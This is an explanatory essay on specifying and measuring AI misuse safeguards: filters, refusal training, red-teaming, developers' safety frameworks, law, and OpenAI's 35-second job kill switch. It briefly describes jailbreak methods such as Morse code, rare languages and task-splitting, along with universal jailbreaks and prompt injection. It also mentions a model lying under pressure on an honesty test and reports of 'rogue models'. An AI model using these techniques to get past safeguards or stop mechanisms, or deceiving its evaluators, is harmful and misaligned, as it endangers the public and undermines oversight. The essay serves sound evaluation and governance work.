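# How to specify and measure the effectiveness of AI safeguards

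## What is an AI safeguard, and what does it mean for one to work?

An AI safeguard is a measure intended to prevent or reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, using software to scan conversations for such requests, and requiring a person to approve an AI agent's purchase before it goes through. The model's developer usually puts safeguards in place, though companies that build products on another firm's model often add their own.

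The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the harms into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, weapons), malfunctions (invented facts, faulty code, bad advice) and systemic risks such as job losses. Technical safeguards mainly address malicious use and malfunctions. Safeguards against malicious use, or misuse, are harder to test because people deliberately try to get around them. If a chatbot gets 2% of tax questions wrong in a fair test, it will probably do about as badly next month on similar questions. But when a filter misses 2% of requests for weapons advice, a person who badly wants the advice will search for requests that get through.

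### Three kinds of safeguard

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sorts misuse safeguards into system, access and maintenance safeguards. It also sets out a five-step process for assessing them.

System safeguards are meant to stop people who already have access to a system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. The most familiar is refusal training, in which human raters score a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. Developers usually follow this with adversarial training, in which they devise attacks that draw harmful answers from the model and then train it to refuse those too. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers with a new idea have a head start. Filters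 are separate programs around the model. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, and either can block what it scores as dangerous. Filters take extra computing power, and some attacks get past them as well.

Access safeguards are meant to keep dangerous people from using a system at all. Developers check customers' identities and close the accounts of people they catch misusing a model. They can also use these checks to give vetted users a more advanced or less restricted system, which UK AISI counts as an access safeguard. Bans depend on monitoring, because someone has to notice the misuse first, and it is hard to notice when a user spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations.

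Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. Developers patch weaknesses quickly, and some pay bounties to outsiders who report them. Maintenance safeguards are needed because people keep inventing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A system that resisted every known jailbreak at release may fail against a new one posted online a month later.

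The scheme leaves out security against model theft, and much of it assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up most of these tools. Anyone can then run a copy without filters or an account that the developer could close, and can choose not to install patches. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, which can be fragile. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo "unlearning" techniques, which suppress a model's dangerous knowledge. Removing the dangerous material from the data before training seems more durable.

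Because each safeguard has weaknesses, developers use several together, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their misses were independent. That independence is doubtful against an attacker. A request written in cipher may get past both filters for the same reason, and researchers have defeated several layers at once with attacks designed to break each one.

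### From activity to effect

People who evaluate aid projects use a results chain to separate what a project team does from what changes as a result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Islamic Development Bank define it in their *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) as the causal sequence of stages that leads to an intervention's objectives. The chain runs from inputs, such as money and staff, through activities and "outputs" to outcomes and impacts. Because "output" in AI means the text or images that a model generates, "deliverable" is a safer name for what the team produces. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of the deliverable, and impacts are the final effects.

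For a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, the resources are engineers, computing power and a collection of requests that biologists have labelled safe or dangerous. The activity is training the filter on that collection, and the deliverable is the filter running in the product. If all goes well, the short-term effect is that dangerous requests go unanswered. The final effect, which is the reason for having the filter, is that fewer people succeed in causing harm. Both are intended effects, meaning changes in the world that the safeguard is supposed to bring about.

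A safeguard can succeed at any one step and still fail at the next. Engineers may train an excellent filter and install it in the chat application, but overlook the programming interface through which other companies use the same model. Even if the filter runs everywhere, users may still get answers to dangerous requests. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues list tricks such as writing the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili or another language that is scarce in training data, and breaking a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. They add that many leading models now resist most of these methods, but people continue to find new ones.

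The last link, between blocking requests and reducing harm, is the hardest to see. Suppose the filter blocks every dangerous request. One user it turns away may download an open-weight model and strip out the safeguards, or find the same facts in a textbook. Another may never have had the laboratory skills to use an answer. In both cases, blocking the request doesn't change the amount of harm.

A developer also has less control over later steps in the chain. OECD/IsDB note that deliverables are within the control of the team that does the work and attributable to it. Effects also depend on attackers, rival developers, police and the companies that sell laboratory supplies. A firm cannot promise fewer attacks in the same way that it can promise a filter by March. This is a fair reason for developers to prefer promises about deliverables, but the public may learn little about its own safety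 from seeing a company keep them.

Evaluators count unintended and negative results as well as intended ones. For a filter, the obvious negative result is blocking a legitimate question, such as one from a vaccine researcher. A filter that blocked everything would prevent all misuse but leave the system with no users.

### Four claims in one word

A company that announces that a safeguard "works" may mean any of four things:

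1. The safeguard exists.
2. It runs as designed.
3. It resists attack.
4. It reduces harm.

Showing that a safeguard exists is easy. A technical description is enough, though inspecting the code and settings is better. Developers often publish this description in a system card, a document about how they built and tested a model.

To show that a safeguard runs as designed, a developer needs records from the live product; a document written before launch isn't enough. The records should show what share of requests passes through the filter, whether requests wait or go through unchecked when the filter is slow or crashes, and how long an account stays open after a monitor flags it. Evaluators use the term "implementation fidelity" for how closely a measure in practice matches its description on paper. Someone with the authority to read the logs can check this without an attacker.

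Testing whether a safeguard resists attack requires people to attack it, so developers engage a red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguard and expose its weaknesses. A red team's result means little without a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by which route. A filter that stops a teenager with a free evening may barely delay a state laboratory, so a claim that a safeguard resists attack can only be judged against a particular kind of attacker.

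*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through such a test for a hypothetical AI assistant. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.) Experts in threat modelling first write a set of misuse requests that covers representative paths to harm. Red-teamers, who may be contractors, employees or outside users, then try to get the assistant to fulfil these requests despite its safeguards. They should have at least the means that the developer expects of a novice attacker, because a weaker team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The test produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how the number of requests fulfilled changes with the time spent evading the safeguards. This is more useful than a pass or fail result because a safeguard that everyone eventually beats may still stop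 people who give up early.

Effort also explains why evaluators worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most requests in a category. An attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new trick for each of those requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Another universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help with cyberattacks.

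A safeguard's measured effectiveness also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues looked at developers' own figures for prompt injection, attacks that use specially designed inputs to get round a model's safeguards. The success rate had fallen over time, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7% per attempt would produce this result, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. A company could then accurately report the same safeguard as 93% or 50% effective, depending on whether it counted one attempt or ten. A red team that finds no weaknesses has not shown that none exist, particularly if it had little time or limited access to the model.

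The claim that a safeguard reduces harm is the hardest of the four to support, because it depends on what would have happened without the safeguard, which nobody can observe. Suppose 200 people a year ask a model for help in making a nerve agent, and a filter stops 190 of them. If none of the 200 had the skill and materials to go through with it, the filter prevented no attacks. If three of them did, but all three were among the ten who got past the filter, it again prevented none. If those three were among the 190 and had nowhere else to turn, it prevented three. The filter's score is 95% in all three cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know who the users are, what they could do unaided, what the model would have added and what other sources they could reach. A red team alone can't supply any of this information. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about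 the example safety case, accordingly treats getting from a safeguard evaluation to a usable conclusion as a separate challenge.

Comparing harm before and after a safeguard is introduced does not isolate the safeguard's effect. Attacks might fall because the police broke up a group, or rise because a rival developer released a more capable model. For the rarest and worst harms, there may be no attacks to count in either period.

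### How well current safeguards work

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a collective expert judgement on this question. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities but that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain". That uncertainty extends to companies' safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protection each calls for. At least 12 companies had one by then, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025.

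The update attributes the uncertainty partly to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods for judging how safeguards perform in the real world over time. Without them, two developers' success rates may be based on different attackers, numbers of attempts and definitions of failure. AI also develops so quickly that a model may be out of date before anyone has gathered systematic data on its safeguards. The update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks, which found that few systematically tested whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

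The full report followed in February 2026, drawing on evidence from before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues call current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient". They also point out that even an effective safeguard does not ensure safety just by existing, since developers differ in whether and how they use it. "Insufficient" is compatible with "uncertain", though it may sound firmer. There is good evidence that determined people can get past current safeguards, and the universal jailbreaks in later models add to it. But hardly anyone has measured how much harm the safeguards still prevent by stopping less determined people.

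## What do developers' safety commitments promise today?

AI developers mostly promise to run tests, install protections and publish reports, and they seldom say how much these steps should reduce harm. When they do name an effect, they tend to leave its size unspecified or describe it as something they expect rather than promise, so outsiders would find it hard to show that they had fallen short.

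Developers have made such commitments since at least July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, invest in protecting model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. These are activities and deliverables on the results chain, so a company could red-team a model, find serious weaknesses and release it anyway without breaking the red-teaming pledge.

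Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Such a rubric can measure whether a company has published evidence of an activity. It can't distinguish poor security from good but undisclosed security, or show whether any of the disclosed work reduced harm.

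At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The last promise is about an effect, keeping risk below a threshold, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had stayed under them. Twelve developers published a framework. Six other signatories, including the French company Mistral AI, had not done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues conducted their survey, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

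### What four frameworks promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using the current version of its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), on July 8, 2026. The policy's plainest promise is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In these reports, the company assesses the dangers of its models and discusses how effective its mitigations are. Anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps this promise, because its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and the next is due by the end of February 2027.

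Anthropic also promises an effect. It commits to keeping filters against help with chemical and biological weapons that are "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first filters of this type that it used. It would break this promise if its current filters let more through under attack than the old ones. But Anthropic doesn't specify the test. Attackers have developed new techniques since the company first measured the old filters, so comparing today's results with the original score would be unfair. A fair comparison would require running both sets of filters against the same attackers, and only Anthropic has easy access to both.

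The same policy makes a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, that developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using their products or stealing their model weights. This standard limits uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the AI system. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but does not promise to, saying it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

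Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy made firmer promises. In the first, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. As late as 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" whenever a model needed safeguards that were not yet ready. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan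 of action, not a set of commitments". That is a little harsh, since Anthropic still firmly promises Risk Reports, but its remaining firm promises are mostly about documents and procedures.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. One of them had a clear performance bar. By January 1, 2027, the company wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. An outsider could have disputed the result on the evidence, which is rare among these promises. However, the goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks, and the company still has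 to block each one it finds.

The second version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. For major deployments, the company promises to "release information about our Preparedness Framework results", including the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying. A major launch without that information would be a breach, though OpenAI decides which launches are major. The framework also requires OpenAI's staff to set out the safeguards "needed to minimize the risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues note that the company defines severe harm quite precisely, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. Leadership may also accept whatever risk remains, so even a disaster would not by itself prove that OpenAI had broken its commitment to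 minimize risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework no longer promises that the safety case for a dangerous model will be updated. In version 2.0, the company wrote that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, from September 2025, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", so it could now let one go out of date without breaking a commitment. The intended effect of safeguards is clearest in version 3.0 for theft of model weights. Google DeepMind links dangerous capabilities to security levels devised by RAND, a research institute, and each level describes the kind of attacker that the security should stop. If such an attacker stole a model, the security would plainly have failed, but the company would not have broken a commitment, because it writes only that stronger security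 "is therefore recommended". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, counts ten commitments that the company strengthened in version 3.1, released in 2026, and six that it weakened or removed.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the weakest framework of the four. In the version of August 2025, the company states that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". That describes a deliverable, but so loosely that it is hard to say what would be missing if the statement were false. If risks become "material and unjustifiable", xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The shutdown would have an effect, but a company that says it may do something keeps its word either way. xAI did once make a promise firm enough to break. It had committed itself to sharing evaluation results, and in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model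 card, the document in which developers usually report them. The press noticed the same month. xAI has revised its framework three times since then, and in the latest revision, in June 2026, it weakened or removed 24 commitments and strengthened 10, as Zhu found.

### Marks out of a hundred

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared all twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each framework scores between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary treatment) on each criterion.

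Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying others. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

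On one criterion, graders looked for proof in advance that a developer's measures against misuse would be sufficient to meet its own thresholds. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored 25%, three scored 10% and three scored zero. The six highest scorers all described some kind of checking, but none showed that its safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI listed possible tests of its safeguards without committing to run them. Anthropic and Meta committed to stress-testing, though Meta did so only for models it wasn't considering for external release. Amazon and Microsoft said they would evaluate their models again with the safeguards switched on.

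Developers had not said precisely how effective their safeguards must be. No company scored above 10% for stating a numerical standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI's score of zero seems severe, given that its framework did cap how often a model may answer restricted queries. OpenAI scored 75% for describing its standard in words, but a tester can't tell from words like "robust" when to stop testing.

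Before building a safeguard, a company can say which test results would satisfy it and what it will do if it doesn't get them, even though it can't yet prove that the safeguard will stop attacks nobody has invented. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy partly required this. For models under its stronger set of safeguards, the company had to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show the system operating within the accepted range of risk. Version 3.4 has no such requirement.

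The grading has limits too. The criterion on proof makes up only 1.75% of the total mark once the weights are multiplied out, so a framework could fail it completely and still score 98%. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could set its danger threshold too high to catch anything and still score well for having set one. The marks measure only what companies commit to on paper, and companies may do more or less than they write down.

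### Promises that change quietly

Readers can hold a company to its framework only if they know when it changes. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions. For each commitment in the older version, he looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. He counted a change as material if it altered what the company had to do, for instance by replacing "must" with "may" or dropping a threshold. He then checked whether someone relying on the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change and its direction.

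Developers' accounts of their revisions usually do not fully describe what changed. Developers had published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned only the general kind of commitment that had changed, or left out the direction of the change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020–2024. It changed this to acceleration "from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

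Across all twelve revisions, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. Developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, and including them lowers that share to 48%. However, a count treats all changes as equal, and a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to pause.

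Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and they often disagreed with his codes on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much better on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is safer to rely on. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and people who write a changelog may simply be proud of what they added.

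### What the law requires

Frameworks now have some legal force in the European Union and California, and the two differ in how far they regulate effectiveness.

Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must put in place safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and must not go ahead with a model unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The robustness requirement covers how well mitigations work, so a developer whose filter fell to simple, well-known attacks would have trouble claiming to have met it. But the Code does not quantify "sufficiently robust", and signatories define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's AI Office can challenge the justification, so the standard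 will depend a good deal on how strictly the Office scrutinizes it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they review whether their mitigations are adequate and how they use third parties to assess the mitigations' effectiveness. The law sets no minimum level of effectiveness. A company that describes a superficial review and carries it out has complied, provided it doesn't mislead the public about the risks. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as violating one's own framework.

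Both regimes also cover revisions. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU Code, it must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can meet either duty with a general explanation that leaves out individual commitments. He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would be enough. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for the rewrite that removed the commitment to pause.

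### Why developers prefer deliverables

Developers have some good reasons to limit what they promise. They can't control what attackers and rivals do. Anthropic says it abandoned unilateral promises because the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. Several companies therefore measure their risk against what competitors' models already make possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each company that lowers its own also lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both are probably right, which is an argument for rules that apply to every company.

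Deliverables are also much easier to verify. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody could dispute the delay, and the company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. People argue for longer about thresholds defined by what AI does in the world. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company reworded it in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*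 (2026), Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing five days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Detailed promises create legal liability, and a law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes alongside its voluntary policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the critic Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's commitments are weaker in the document where breaking them could lead to fines. Fines could also push companies to do what they have already promised. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

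A promise to achieve an effect is not always more demanding than a promise to use specific safeguards, because it binds a developer only if someone else can tell when the effect is missing. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a detailed list of safeguards with what it called "more outcome-focused" requirements, and gave flexibility as the reason. A single unscanned conversation is enough to show that a company has broken a promise to scan every conversation, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable", because the company decides what is acceptable.

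In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors who can't easily judge the quality of an organisation's work tend to check its systems for controlling the work instead. The organisation learns to build systems that auditors can check, and the audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved. Power called such audits rituals of verification. Anthropic's annual outside review comes close to his description, since the company says the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that every Risk Report appeared on time, with all the required headings, without forming an opinion on whether the filters stop anyone.

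Procedures are still worth checking. A company that skips its evaluations won't discover that a filter is weak, and a missed deadline may be the first sign of trouble that outsiders see. Outside review can also go beyond procedure and assess a company's claims about risk. METR had access to extensive non-public data when it examined Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but disagreed about how clearly the models had stayed below the early-warning threshold.

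## How can a commitment be written as an effect?

A commitment written as an effect states what a safeguard will achieve, in enough detail that someone outside the company could show it to be false. It needs seven parts: the harm, the actor, the threshold, the conditions and period, the required confidence, the evidence, and the consequence of not meeting the commitment. Developers usually specify only some of these.

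### The seven parts

The harm has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. "Biological misuse" could cover both a plan to release anthrax and a student's question about how anthrax kills. xAI (2025) was more specific in its December 2025 framework, listing critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon for which its models should withhold detailed help, such as getting round supply-chain controls.

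The commitment needs to state how much skill, money and time the actor has, because no safeguard stops everyone. In the same document, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. If a criminal gang had stolen the weights, that statement would have been false. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) instead names the security standards it works from and promises to keep a document identifying the attackers it has in mind. A theft would not make either statement false, though an auditor can check a company against a named standard. METR offers developers template wording that also covers resources. Under that wording, a model is intolerable if, for example, it can carry out state-level cyberattacks for no more than human experts would cost.

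The threshold is the amount of failure that counts as too much. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives no threshold when it calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a given level of effectiveness. The developer would also have to use risk modelling to show why that level of effectiveness is enough.

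The conditions and period define where and for how long a commitment holds. The developer has to list the products and interfaces the commitment covers and any exemptions for vetted customers. If the commitment doesn't state a period, a company can pass a test at launch and say nothing about the following year.

The required confidence matters because tests only sample the possible attacks, and a safeguard may withstand 20 of them by chance. The evidence part covers who runs the test, how they run it, and what they will publish.

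The last part of a commitment is what happens if the developer misses it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises developers to be ready to pause development or deployment if the measures they promised for a threshold are not in place. OpenAI has a similar clause for its highest risk level, "Critical". The company will "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate standards for safeguards and security (quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI end the halt once it had written the standards down, even if it had not yet built anything that met them.

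The law can also attach a consequence to breaking a commitment. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that fines could reach millions of dollars.

### UK AISI's five steps

UK AISI's process for assessing misuse safeguards supplies several of these parts. In the first step, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve. Most developers already have usage policies that tell customers what they may not do, and UK AISI shows how to convert one. The rule "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. This moves the obligation from the customer to the developer, who has missed the requirement if a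 customer uses the model to launch an attack. Since nobody can prevent every attack, UK AISI also wants the developer to say which attackers it is considering and what it assumes.

The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards. Deliverables such as filters, identity checks and bug bounties belong in this plan because they are means of meeting the requirement. The developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.

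In the third step, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red-teaming the whole system or a single component, running the safeguards on existing collections of requests, or automated attacks. Red-teaming gives stronger evidence than a fixed collection of requests because red-teamers adapt when a filter blocks them. UK AISI emphasizes the role of third parties, who can either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.

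In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments after release. In the fifth, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. UK AISI would like developers to show this justification to outsiders for criticism and to publish a version of it, redacted if necessary. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in.

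Writing the requirement before seeing the red team's results stops a developer from choosing one that it already knows it has met. But the developer still makes the final judgement itself, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same results unless the requirement includes a number. The consequence of failing also has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's safety framework or a regulator.

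### A worked example

Suppose a company announces, "We will deploy a classifier for biological misuse." A classifier is the program inside a filter that scores text as dangerous or safe. The company keeps this promise if any such classifier runs anywhere, however badly it works.

UK AISI rewrites the commitment as "Our safeguards will prevent users from getting help with biological weapons." This describes an effect, but it is too strong, because a single helpful answer would disprove it, and too vague, because people could disagree about what counts as help.

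The next version defines the harm and the actor. Outside biologists write 50 requests that cover the main steps towards a weapon and judge whether an answer would really help someone attempting that step. The actor is a novice with a biology degree, no experience of handling dangerous pathogens, $1,000 and 40 hours. The promise becomes "Novices will not get useful answers to half or more of these requests", so a tester knows whom to recruit and what to count.

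"Will not" still means never, so the company needs to set a threshold and a confidence level. Suppose it promises that no more than 5% of novices will succeed, and wants to show this with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that *n* novices would all fail is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the company needs to test 59 novices and have all of them fail. If it tested only 30 and all of them failed, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the same confidence level.

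A good safeguard can also fail a small test by chance. If only 1% of novices could succeed, the safeguard would be five times better than the company promised, but at least one of the 59 would still succeed about 45% of the time, and the company would fail the test. If the company paid for 93 red-teamers instead, it could allow one success at the same confidence, and the same safeguard would pass about 76% of the time.

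With the remaining parts, the commitment might read:

> While we offer this model, no more than 5% of novices, as defined above, will get useful answers to half or more of the 50 requests. This applies to every product and interface the public can use to access the model. An independent tester will recruit 93 novices before release and every six months afterwards, and will publish how many succeed. If more than one succeeds, we will restrict biology answers to vetted users within seven days, until the model passes a new test.

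The numbers are illustrative, but a third party could now show in several ways that the company had broken its commitment. The tester might count four successes and see no restriction after a week. A customer might find an interface that lacks the filter and does badly when tested. A rival group might repeat the experiment with 59 other novices and see eight succeed, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

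The last two sentences of the commitment also put the burden of proof on the company. With two successes out of 93, the company hasn't shown that 5% or fewer of novices can get through. Under this wording, that is enough to trigger the restriction, even though the result doesn't prove that more than 5% can.

The company could still meet this commitment by refusing every question about biology, so it should add a second ceiling, such as blocking no more than 1% of ordinary questions from students and researchers. The commitment also covers only a short-term effect, withholding answers from novices. It doesn't cover someone with 400 hours, or the number of attacks in the world.

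### xAI's ceiling on restricted answers

xAI once had a number of this kind. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) left its thresholds open, printing "X%" with 15% as an example for a virology test. By that summer it had a figure, which it kept in the December version: it would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. xAI built the set with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

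This is an effect with a threshold, and an outsider with access to the questions could have checked it. It is doubtful that the test measures the intended effect. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI did not say whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, the test measures how a model responds to people who ask openly for dangerous help and give up when it refuses. Serious attackers reword their requests and try again, so even a low answer rate per query may not stop them.

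The ceiling also treats all queries alike. A model would pass if it refused 96 questions with textbook answers and answered the four an attacker needed to build a working weapon. xAI had already identified the critical steps, so it could have set a separate limit for each one. The company also set no ceiling on refusals of the harmless questions in the set.

Once xAI had the figure, it did not say whether it had met the limit, according to AI Lab Watch. Its second threshold, for dishonesty, required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models under pressure contradict the answers they otherwise give. xAI played down Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results, saying people would use the model mainly for coding, although the threshold made no exception for coding models.

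xAI's current framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, no longer includes the 1-in-20 ceiling. xAI now says it will proceed only if it determines the risks to be acceptable. It compares evaluation results with risk tiers and safety margins, and the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". There are good reasons to look beyond a single benchmark, and the old one was weak, but xAI could have kept the number as a minimum requirement and added judgement on top. An outsider could have shown that a model broke the old ceiling by answering, for example, 8% of restricted queries, but no outsider can show that xAI failed to reach an overall judgement.

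### OpenAI's 35 seconds

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI presented Control Room, a central system for tracking and halting the jobs that run on its research computers. According to the company, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the "maximum time" between Control Room receiving an instruction to stop a job and further progress becoming impossible is 35 seconds.

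In the mechanism that *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes, Control Room gives each job an identity number when the job starts. Whenever the job needs a model to generate something, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engines refuse its requests. The delay arises because the engines store permissions briefly to cope with the traffic. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

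OpenAI put the check in the engines because the code researchers write for individual experiments changes constantly and may be faulty. Stopping an experiment therefore doesn't depend on its code responding to a stop command. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it is back. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continuously scans for engines started without the check.

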